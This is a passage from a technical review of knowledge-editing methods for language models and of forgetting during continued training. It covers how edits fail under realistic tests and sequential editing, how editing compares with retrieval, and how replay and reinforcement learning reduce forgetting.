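They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because all layers add to the same residual stream. A successful edit therefore does not show that the edited weights stored the fact, just as the two unrelated repairs to Qwen3.5-0.8B did not show what had caused its loops. Tracing did point to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, but it helps little in choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact.

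### Facts that follow from an edit

Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so the reverse statement needs a separate edit. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris often can't name it when prompted for a landmark in Paris, though a person who learned the same fact could.

This limitation follows from the method. ROME changes how a layer responds to the key for "Space Needle", and a question about landmarks in Paris doesn't mention the Space Needle, so it doesn't produce that key. A question that needs two facts, such as which river flows through the city where the Space Needle stands, does produce the key. But ROME optimises the new value only to make the model output "Paris", so later layers may not use that value as a step towards the Seine.

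*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that edited models often fail such questions because they overfit to the edited sentence. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) uses two collections that test implied facts, RippleEdits, with 4,655 usable examples, and MQuAKE, with 3,000. Ren and colleagues note that many evaluations of editing still leave out portability. *PropMEND* (2025) changes the losses used to train MEND's networks so that edits carry over to related knowledge.

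### Editing under realistic conditions

Even reliability, the easiest of the four tests, depends on how researchers measure it. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections and used six editing methods to correct the ones a model got wrong, starting each edit from the original model. Averaged over the six methods, the edited Llama 2 7B answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, compared with about 96% in earlier work.

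The lower scores were mainly due to the change in test, because edits from zsRE and CounterFact also scored much lower when re-tested. Most earlier studies had used teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer while the model predicts the next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with "Pablo", teacher forcing replaces "Pablo" with "Horacio", and the model gets credit if it continues with "Coppola". Earlier studies also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model would have added.

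Yang and colleagues made the test more realistic one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Test condition | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
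| A language model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Output runs until the model stops | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

The last step causes the largest drop for every method. Edited models often gave the right answer but then repeated a name several times or contradicted themselves. One model's output for when April Fools' Day ends was "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". In such cases the edit did put the new answer into the model, so the final row understates how often editing changes a model's predictions, though it is still the best guide to what a user would see.

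*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much teacher forcing inflates scores. Before any edit, Llama 3 8B scored 45.7% on the new answers with teacher forcing, compared with 18.1% when it had to write each answer unaided. AlphaEdit scored 96.2% with teacher forcing and 78.0% without it.

Teacher forcing, which trains the model to predict each token from the correct text before it, can also weaken the edit. Some editing methods use it to insert a whole passage of new facts. According to *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), the earlier sentences make the later facts easy to predict during training, so the training signal understates how much the model still has to learn. The model then recalls those later facts poorly when asked about them without the passage.

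Some researchers have accepted the criticism of the tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes unaided generation one of its core measures, because a single wrong token can send the rest of an answer off course. Yang and colleagues still consider efficient weight editing worth pursuing, though they accept that methods which put the new information in the prompt may answer questions better. They left those methods out of their tests.

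### Negation and true-or-false questions

An edited model may pass a realistic test and still fail to choose the new answer when the old one is listed beside it. Gu and colleagues gave edited models a multiple-choice question that listed the old answer, the new answer and sometimes "uncertain". The models chose the new answer much less often than one would expect from their scores on ordinary editing tests. Gu and colleagues conclude that editing often changes what a model writes without replacing what it had stored. However, listing the old answer also cues the model to give it, so the test partly measures how well an edit withstands that cue.

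*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* uses simpler questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods, on four collections and two models. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They asked the edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should not answer "English".

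On CounterFact, Llama 3 8B edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6% of the normal prompts and 73.1% of the negated ones. When edited with the negated sentence instead, the model still gave the new answer to 83.0% of the normal prompts. The paper concludes that all nine editing methods collapse on all four datasets, but its results are more mixed. On Wiki-Counterfact, models edited with the nine methods gave the new answer to 65 to 78% of the normal prompts and only 4 to 8% of the negated ones.

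Part of the failure follows from how these editors work. A language model processes text from left to right, so its computation at the token "Darrieux" cannot depend on whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The key is therefore the same for both sentences, and in both cases the editor searches for a value that makes "English" the next word. Later layers could still take account of "not", but the edit does not train them to. The comparison also needs a baseline, because a model that handles negation badly may repeat its original answers after "is not" as well.

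In a true-or-false test that avoids negation, Liu, Xu and colleagues asked edited versions of Qwen2.5-7B whether statements of the new facts were true. On CounterFact, MEMIT's edits produced the new answer 93.4% of the time, but the model judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. With the other eight methods, it judged between 27% and 36% correctly. Guessing would score 50%, so most of these edits created a strong link from a subject to a word without making the model accept the corresponding statement.

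Liu, Xu and colleagues blame the objective, which specifies when the model should output the new answer but not when it shouldn't. They call for tests to include negative examples. Five of the nine critics later co-wrote *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, which improves how locate-then-edit methods handle edits made one after another. The paper keeps MEMIT's objective, which includes neither negated sentences nor true-or-false questions.

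## How many edits can a model take before it breaks?

Facts keep changing, so a developer who relies on editing will soon have to edit a model that has already been edited. Models withstand far fewer edits made one at a time than edits made together in one batch. Liu and colleagues used MEMIT and AlphaEdit to make 10,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time, to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. By about 2,000 edits with either method, the model no longer gave the new answers reliably and had become much worse at telling positive sentences from negative ones. When the researchers made all 10,000 edits in one batch, the model could still do both.

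The breaking point depends on how researchers group the edits. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, but in groups of 100, so the weights changed only 100 times. MEMIT destroyed the model's general abilities within 3,000 edits, while AlphaEdit took 8,000 edits to do the same. The choice of facts also matters. On the zsRE dataset, AlphaEdit still scored 90.6% on the new answers after 10,000 edits.

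### How the changes add up

Let k be the key of a new edit, and r the gap between the value the editor wants and the original layer's output for that key. Let C stand for λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ, the term that protects the old facts, and set λ₁ to 1. Sequential editors update the total change Δ in one of three ways:

Ignoring past edits: Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + r kᵀ (C + k kᵀ)⁻¹

Using past edits as a constraint: Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + r kᵀ Aₜ⁻¹

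Reproducing the batch solution: Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + (r − Δₜ₋₁k) kᵀ Aₜ⁻¹

Here Aₜ is C plus the sum of k kᵀ over all edits so far, so it measures how heavily the edits have used each direction. Repeated MEMIT edits follow the first rule, and AlphaEdit follows a version of the second. Liu and colleagues derived the third. Earlier edits already add Δₜ₋₁k to the output for the new key, so subtracting it leaves the new edit to add only what is missing. They prove that after every step this rule gives exactly the same matrix as one batch edit would.

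The difference is easiest to see in a matrix with a single entry. Let C, k and r all equal 1. The first edit changes the entry by 1/2 under every rule. The second edit adds another 1/2 under the first rule and 1/3 under the second. Under the third it adds (1 − 1/2)/3, or 1/6, for a total of 2/3, which is also the batch solution for two edits. The totals then diverge:

| Edits | Ignoring past edits | Past edits as a constraint | Batch solution |
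|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues prove that the same pattern limits the growth of real layers. They measure a matrix by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If no gap is longer than c_r and no key longer than c_k, then after t edits the norm exceeds its original value by at most

- c_r t / (2√λ_min) when the editor ignores past edits,
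- c_r c_k (1 + ln t) / α when it uses them as a constraint,
- c_r c_k / α when it reproduces the batch solution.

λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ, and α measures how well the keys cover all input directions. The logarithm appears because Aₜ grows with each edit, so the edit at step t can add only about 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/t grows like ln t.

These are worst cases. In the single-entry example, the gap is the same for every edit, however far earlier edits have moved the output. It would shrink if the editor measured it on the current model. The last two bounds also assume that the edited keys cover every input direction. In Llama 3 8B, 10,000 keys cannot do this because the edited layers have 14,336 inputs. And c_r and c_k can grow as the weights grow, so the theorem does not rule out the explosive growth that Liu and colleagues saw just before models collapsed.

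Their measurements still follow the predicted order. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT greatly slows the model's decline but does not stop it. In Qwen3-8B, the norm of the most affected layer rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000, and the norms of the other four edited layers grew by 4 to 12%. Over the same span, the success rate on CounterFact fell from 98.8% to 91.3%, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%.

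### What the batch-equivalent rule costs

The editor doesn't need a list of past edits, because Aₜ summarises them. For each edited layer of Llama 3 8B, it stores the inverse of Aₜ (0.8 gigabytes) and the original weight matrix (0.2 gigabytes). Older editors already store a matrix as large as Aₜ, so only the original weights take extra memory, about 1 gigabyte for five layers, however many edits follow.

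Rounding errors are a bigger problem. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and a rule that builds each result on the last one carries its errors forward. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of computing the same rule on Qwen3-8B, using CounterFact:

| Computation | Success after 2,000 edits | Success after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| One batch, for comparison | 97.6% | 91.3% |
| Recompute the weights from the original matrix at each step | 97.6% | 91.3% |
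| Update the weights step by step, but invert Aₜ afresh | 96.9% | 88.2% |
| Update both the weights and the inverse step by step | 95.3% | 81.2% |

The fast version is the least accurate. It made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in 9 hours, compared with 15 to 28 hours for older methods. Getting the exact batch result requires inverting a large matrix at every step, as the older methods do, which removes most of the speed advantage.

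The proof also requires the edited layers to be independent. MEMIT normally spreads each fact over several layers, so an edit to one layer changes the keys that reach the next. The sequential rule then no longer reproduces the batch solution, but it still works. After 10,000 sequential CounterFact edits, 89.7% or 93.8% of them succeeded, depending on how the target values were chosen, compared with 92.1% for a batch.

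### Which directions does editing damage?

A growing norm shows that the weights have changed a lot, but not why the change ruins unrelated abilities. Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason in the structure of the weight matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into a sum:

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term measures how far the input extends along the direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by σᵢ, and writes it along uᵢ. The terms with the largest σᵢ are the dominant ones. With only the top terms that make up 5% of the sum of all σᵢ, Llama 3 8B retained 62.6% of its performance on four language-understanding tasks, though guessing would also earn part of the score because these tasks offer only two or three possible answers. Random changes of equal size sharply reduced performance when added to the dominant terms but had almost no effect when added to the weakest ones.

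Repeated editing disturbs the dominant directions. Over the course of 2,000 MEMIT edits, these directions rotated until they were nearly at right angles to the originals, and the model collapsed. The timing doesn't show whether the rotation caused the collapse or the reverse, because performance fell rapidly after 1,000 edits, while the overall similarity of the dominant part dropped sharply only after about 1,500.

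Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence with an intervention called REVIVE. It takes the update from any editor, rewrites it as a sum of terms αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, deletes every term that reads from or writes to a dominant direction, and applies the rest. After 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMIT's success rate was 0.1% without this filter and 83.5% with it. Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their general performance after 10,000 edits, and the filtered editors remained well ahead of the unfiltered ones at 20,000. REVIVE does not prevent side effects, however, and the score on CounterFact prompts about similar subjects fell from 89.7% before editing to 62.2% after 10,000 edits with MEMIT and REVIVE.

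Other methods also trim updates after an editor has computed them. Liu and colleagues tested four of these methods on a version of AlphaEdit that ignored past edits, and all four delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits. They did not test REVIVE, which was tested on edits made in groups of 100, an easier test than making them one at a time.

Ren and colleagues give a different explanation, based on the layer's activations instead of its weights. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction has a singular value about 130 million times that of the weakest. They define the relative change along a direction as

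R = |c| / s

where c is the change that an edit causes along that direction and s is the typical size of the activations there. A change of 0.01 gives R = 0.001 where s is 10, but R = 100 where s is 0.0001. If successive edits push the same way, R grows in proportion to their number.

For MEMIT and ROME, reliability was lower when typical values of R were higher (correlations of −0.96 and −0.86), but AlphaEdit showed no clear relationship. These correlations are weak evidence that a high R causes the damage, because both increase as edits accumulate. A high R also cannot be enough to break a model, because a single ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit edit pushed R above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions at most of the layers tested, and models still work after one edit. At several layers, the average change in the activations was identical for the three methods even though they calculate different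 updates, so some of the measured change may not come from the edits.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because REVIVE treats weak directions of the weight matrix as safe to edit, whereas Ren and colleagues treat weak directions of the activations it produces as fragile. Some conflict remains, because a matrix that writes weakly along a direction will usually produce little activity there, so REVIVE probably moves edits towards the directions where Ren and colleagues expect the most distortion. Models survive longer as a result, which supports protecting the dominant directions during editing. Ren and colleagues call their theory a hypothesis and do not claim that weak directions carry important information.

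Growth in the weights may explain much of the damage in either case. Zhang and colleagues found that 10,000 MEMIT edits increased the norm of one GPT-J matrix from 106 to 20,947. With REVIVE, the norm rose only to 163.

### Why normalisation keeps long sequences stable

Some editors survive long sequences without protecting any particular directions. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, noticed that several of them, including UltraEdit and RLEdit, share one step. For each edit, they join the layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to its output into one vector z. They then standardise every entry:

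z̃ = (z − m) / s

Here m and s are the running mean and standard deviation of that entry over all edits so far. The editor calculates the weight change from z̃ instead of z. When Ma and colleagues removed this step, performance collapsed in sequences of up to 20,000 edits on Llama 3 8B. With the step, the second half of a sequence went better after the first half than on its own, so early edits even helped later ones.

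They explain this as a feedback loop. Each edit improves the estimate of the typical gradient. An accurate estimate keeps the weight changes small and nearly at right angles to one another, so they interfere little. Because the changes are small, the gradients stay similar and the estimate is still accurate for the next edit. Like the batch-equivalent rule, this method keeps a summary of past edits instead of the edits themselves.

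The proof assumes that the distribution of gradients changes more and more slowly as editing continues. Ma and colleagues support this by showing that their running estimates settle. But a running mean tends to settle anyway, because each new group of edits counts for less. If the groups are equal in size, the 200th moves the running mean by only 1/200 of the difference between that mean and the group's own. This evidence for why normalisation matters is much weaker than the removal experiment's evidence that it does.

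### Editing compared with retrieval

A developer can avoid accumulated damage by leaving the weights alone and storing new facts as text. Ren and colleagues compared a retrieval method called SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning) with nine methods that train or change parameters. SCR finds stored facts relevant to a question, filters them and adds them to the prompt. Three of the five researchers had proposed SCR in an earlier paper. The models wrote their answers unaided, and another language model judged them, agreeing with human judges in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

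These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after sequential edits covering the whole of their zsRE test set:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| ROME | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE | 2.8% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 35.5% |
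| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% | 55.6% |

Locality is low even for the unedited model because the judge compared answers with the correct ones, not with the model's earlier answers. The gap is largest in portability, where a model given the new fact in its prompt can reason from it but an edited model usually can't.

SCR had the highest average on every model and collection. The next table compares it with the best parameter-editing method in each sequential test:

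| Model | Facts | Best parameter editor | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | zsRE | WISE, 6.6% | 52.5% |
| Mistral 7B | zsRE | Fine-tuning, 6.1% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | zsRE | AlphaEdit, 24.2% | 60.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | zsRE | AlphaEdit, 14.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | zsRE | WISE, 4.5% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wiki-Counterfact | AlphaEdit, 16.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Events | WISE, 26.9% | 52.0% |

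The test on events somewhat favours retrieval, because SCR received the original description of each event, while the parameter editors received separate facts that GPT-4o had extracted from it. The Qwen3-14B results do not include AlphaEdit, which was the best parameter editor in three of the other six tests.

Reasoning models pose a further problem for editing, because they can start with the edited answer and then reason their way to a different one. After an edit that made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, the DeepSeek model began with "Dagobert", then questioned that answer and settled on Clovis I. The effect on its mathematical ability depended on the editing method. Its average score on five mathematics tests was 53.5% before editing, 53.1% after 100 AlphaEdit edits, and zero after 100 ROME edits.

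Ren and colleagues also gave edited models the same retrieval system, SCR. Using SCR on the full zsRE set, the model edited with AlphaEdit averaged 48.6%, compared with 55.7% for the unedited model, so editing the weights made the results worse.

#### What retrieval costs and where it fails

Retrieval makes every answer slower. With 1,000 stored facts, SCR took 1.75 seconds per question on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.83 for a model edited with AlphaEdit. But AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds per edit, while adding a fact to SCR's store took almost no time. For 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit therefore takes less total time than SCR after about 15,000 questions, a number a popular model would reach quickly.

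The wrong facts can also reach the prompt. When the store grew from 100 to 1,000 facts, SCR's reliability fell from 95% to 86% with three facts retrieved per question. SCR can also substantially affect answers to unrelated questions. In a stricter test of locality, only 46% of its answers to these questions exactly matched the original model's after sequential updates, compared with 67% for WISE and 1.3% for AlphaEdit. On Wiki-Counterfact, SCR reduced Llama 2 7B's locality score from 29.7% to 11.6%. For single edits to Qwen3-14B, SCR was less reliable than ROME (49.3% compared with 68.5%), though its average was still higher.

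The comparison does not include the batch-equivalent editors, which came later. Liu and colleagues tested one of these, a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit, against IKE, which puts examples of the new facts into the prompt. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, IKE succeeded on every edited prompt and AlphaEdit on 92.5%. On paraphrases, AlphaEdit succeeded on 71.4% and IKE on 51.2%. AlphaEdit also took a quarter of the time per question. But they did not test SCR or portability, so their results do not refute the case for retrieval, which is strongest where the model has to reason from the new fact.

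### Do larger models withstand more edits?

Wider models may be able to take more edits, because a matrix with d inputs can map at most d independent keys to freely chosen values. However, d is not a strict limit on useful edits, because an edit only has to make the right word the most probable one. The edited layers of GPT-2 XL have 6,400 inputs each, yet the batch-equivalent AlphaEdit succeeded on 90.2% of 10,000 edits spread over five layers.

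The measurements show no consistent benefit from size. Liu and colleagues report success rates after 6,000 sequential edits for two older methods, SimIE and HSE, which try to protect earlier edits:

| Method and facts | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | GPT-J (6 billion) | Llama 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimIE, CounterFact | 53.0% | 48.7% | 0% |
| HSE, CounterFact | 77.0% | 81.0% | 64.6% |
| SimIE, zsRE | 43.2% | 74.1% | 74.8% |
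| HSE, zsRE | 74.8% | 84.8% | 97.8% |

The largest model did worst on CounterFact and best on zsRE. The three models also differ in design and training data, so even a consistent trend would not have shown that size was the cause.

Ren and colleagues tested the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. After the full sequence of zsRE edits, ROME, MEMIT and MEND had reduced both models' scores to almost zero. AlphaEdit's reliability was zero on the smaller model and 28% on the larger, so size may help. But the choice of model family matters more than the difference between 7 and 13 billion parameters, since AlphaEdit scored almost zero on Mistral 7B and 69.5% on Llama 3.1 8B.

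The largest model in either comparison has 14 billion parameters, a two-hundredth of Kimi K3's total. All of these models are dense, so the results don't show how many edits a trillion-parameter MoE model could take.

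## What does a model forget when it is trained further, and does size help?

Developers teach a model a new language, a profession or a year of news by training it further instead of editing it fact by fact. This training can cause catastrophic forgetting, which standard tests may not reveal. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its scores for general knowledge and following instructions rose slightly, but its multilingual scores fell by 16.4%.

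### Why new training changes old behaviour

Suppose a model has two weights and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights are 1, so it gives the right answer, 2, for an old input, (1, 1). A developer then trains it to output 3 for a new input, (1, 0). w₂ has no effect on that output, so its gradient is zero and training changes only w₁, from 1 to 3. The model now outputs 4 instead of 2 for the old input.

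The weights (3, −1) would give the right answer for both inputs, and training on both examples together would find them. Training on the new example alone leaves w₂ unchanged. With a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, this training would reach the same wrong weights more slowly.

With a third requirement, such as an output of 5 for the input (0, 1), no pair of weights meets all three. Better training can't prevent forgetting caused by this lack of capacity, though it can prevent forgetting caused by missing data.

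### Words that the new data never uses

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of the forgetting in some language models to the output matrix, which holds one vector, called an output embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. They trained models on Korean text while holding chosen groups of parameters at their original values. In five models of about 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, freezing the output-embedding entries with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31 to 51%, and the models learned Korean just as well.

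The gradient for the output embedding of token t is

(pₜ − yₜ) h

where h is the final vector at that position, pₜ is the probability that the model gives to token t, and yₜ is 1 if t really comes next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never appears in the new data, yₜ is always 0. Every position therefore pushes its score down a little, and nothing pushes it back up.

These pushes are tiny because pₜ is tiny, but the usual training algorithm, Adam, enlarges them. It divides the average gradient by its typical size:

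step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is always 5 × 10⁻⁸ and ε has its usual value of 10⁻⁸, the step is 83% of the learning rate, almost as large as the step for a parameter whose gradient is a million times larger. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts the step to 0.05% of the learning rate.

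Han and colleagues raised ε for the output matrix alone in eight models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In seven of them, this removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting, in most runs without reducing what the model learned. The smallest model broke down at its usual learning rate, and the change helped it only at a lower one. The freezing experiments covered only models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the evidence that forgetting occurs in the same place in larger models is indirect.

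How much a model forgets also depends on the new data. A 410-million-parameter model's loss on other kinds of text rose by 0.04 after training on mathematics, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean, which uses the least of the old vocabulary. When two models were trained on English instructions, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting, while freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% in one model and 40% in the other. Repairs have to be made during training, because removing the drift afterwards recovered less than 5% of the loss. Other changes in the same matrix had already compensated for the drift.

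### Lower learning rates and low-rank adapters

Smaller steps reduce forgetting in real networks, unlike in the two-weight example. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with models of 6 million parameters, but found diminishing returns. At low rates, halving the learning rate simply doubles the number of steps needed to learn the new data.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

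W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the addition has 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The middle dimension, here 16, is called the rank. LoRA saves memory, and people often expect it to reduce forgetting because it restricts how W can change.

Biderman and colleagues (2024) reported the expected pattern in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Thede and colleagues found the same pattern when they used LoRA to train medium-sized models on legal data. With lower ranks, the models kept more of their old abilities but learned less law.

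Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more. They pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Every method used the same low learning rate, which probably put LoRA at a disadvantage. In experiments by Han and colleagues, the best learning rate for LoRA was ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The low rate could explain why LoRA learned less, but not why it forgot more.

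In Han and colleagues' experiments on Korean, LoRA reduced forgetting by 12% but learning by 27%, even at its best rate. Most of the reduction in forgetting came from leaving the output matrix frozen, as LoRA normally does. When they trained that matrix as well, forgetting rose 23-fold. LoRA therefore seems to be mainly a way to retain more by learning less, and the balance depends on which matrices stay frozen.

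### Replay and the penalty on changed predictions

Replay supplies the information that was missing in the two-weight example. Marek and colleagues write the loss as

L = L_new + λ L_replay

where L_new is the usual next-token loss on the new data and λ sets how much the old data counts. L_replay can be the same next-token loss on old text. It can also be a penalty on changed predictions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over every position in the old text:

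L_replay = Σᵥ p₀(v) log (p₀(v) / p(v))

For each token v in the vocabulary, p₀(v) is the probability that the original model gives to v as the next token, and p(v) is the probability from the model being trained. The penalty is zero when the two distributions are identical. Because it compares whole distributions, its gradients are less noisy than those from a single recorded next token.

Outsiders who lack the pretraining data can sample a substitute from the model. Marek and colleagues first tried this on a model of 2 million parameters that learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Each new task wiped out the earlier ones without replay, but the model forgot nothing when it was also trained on examples generated by a frozen copy of itself. In the 205-million-parameter model, self-generated text protected old abilities as well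 as the pretraining text did.

Chat models are a harder case because they normally produce answers instead of general text. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it wrote passages resembling pretraining data, including the start of a clinical trial report and some Python code. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing chips. The KL penalty on the self-generated text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Next-token training on another developer's pretraining data caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because it gave the model a second unfamiliar distribution to learn.

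This was their only experiment on a model with a billion parameters or more, and its three tests would not show changes in style or refusals. Thede and colleagues found some of the largest losses in these areas. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma models' answers were 39% shorter by the study's measure, and the models attempted incomplete requests 55% less often.

Marek and colleagues usually replayed a batch of old text a quarter the size of each new batch. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this adds about a third to the training computation, including the frozen model's predictions but not the generation of the samples. But replay also makes high learning rates safe, so training can finish in fewer steps.

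Developers also have to decide how much old text to replay, and which texts. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that scores old and new texts and fills each batch with the highest-scoring ones. An old text scores highly if the model now predicts it worse than the original model did, and a new text scores highly if the model predicts it worse than a specialist model trained only on new data. On legal text, a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way forgot 43% less than one trained with a fixed 10% share of old text, and learned about as much. Scoring two candidates for every text used adds roughly two-thirds to the computation, and the specialist needs its own training run.

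### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning works with the model's own answers instead of answers that someone else wrote, which can leave the rest of the model's behaviour closer to the original. Suppose a model sees a picture of an even digit and may name any even digit. Two kinds of training could both make it right 99% of the time:

| | "4" | "2" | "3" | KL divergence from the original |
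|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After rewarding any even digit | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% | 0.43 |
| After training on the label "2" | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained small image classifiers on a task like this one. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. They also calculated which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from the kind of solution it tends to find, which supervised training can also find if it is given suitable examples.

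They also trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while supervised training lowered them. Here KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found similar forgetting from both methods. It is weak evidence against a difference, because it compared released models that had different training data and had not reached equal performance on a common task. Thede and colleagues found a large difference with a related method, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Under matched training conditions, abilities fell by an average of 2.7% with this method and 12.7%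 with supervised fine-tuning.

### Models with no room left

Replay can't help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. By those estimates, a model with 6 million parameters can hold at most 3 megabytes. They trained one on 100 billion tokens (hundreds of gigabytes of text, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter) and another on only 20 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish with the KL penalty.

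The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one improved at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and λ only set the balance between the two. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss on the new language.

Some popular small models have had even more training for their size. Qwen3's smallest version has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. The same amount of text would give Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, only 13 tokens per parameter. If capacity depends on total parameters in MoE models too, the largest models should have far more room for new material. But tokens per parameter is a crude measure of how full a model is, because repetitive text takes up little space. Marek and colleagues did not measure the stored information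 directly.

### Do larger models forget less?

The cleanest evidence that size helps comes from very small models, most with no more than 46 million parameters. Marek and colleagues pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss, then fine-tuned them until they reached the same loss on new data. The larger models forgot less. Because the losses matched at both stages, the comparison isolates the effect of spare capacity. Replay reduced forgetting more than size did.

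Harmon and colleagues studied much larger released models and counted forgetting question by question. A model that scores 80% before and after training may have lost 10% of the answers and gained another 10%, which an average would hide. They also correct for lucky guesses:

adjusted forgetting = F − (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

F is the share of questions the model got right before training and wrong after it, a and b are its accuracy before and after, and k is the number of options. With four options, the 10% loss in this example becomes 8.7%.

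By this measure, larger models forgot slightly less after continued pretraining on code or mathematics, after instruction tuning and after light training in reasoning. After heavy reasoning training, no single factor explained the results. Harmon and colleagues also list an earlier study by Luo and colleagues in which larger models forgot more. This may be because larger models start with more right answers to lose.

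Thede and colleagues trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting. Smaller models did lose more of some abilities, such as mathematics and citing the right source. The study used the same training settings for all seven, which may suit some sizes better than others, and stopped training after one pass through the data, even if some models had learned more than others. Either choice could hide a modest benefit from size. The 80-billion-parameter model was also the only mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, and differences between the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families were large.

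| Study | What was equal across sizes | What counted as forgetting | Did larger models forget less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marek and colleagues | Loss before and after fine-tuning | Higher loss on pretraining text | Yes |
| Harmon and colleagues | The test questions; training varied | Right answers that became wrong | Slightly, except after heavy reasoning training |
| Thede and colleagues | Training settings and data | Relative decline across many abilities | Not consistently |
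| Han and colleagues | Number of new tokens | Higher loss on old kinds of text | Yes, but with less training per parameter |

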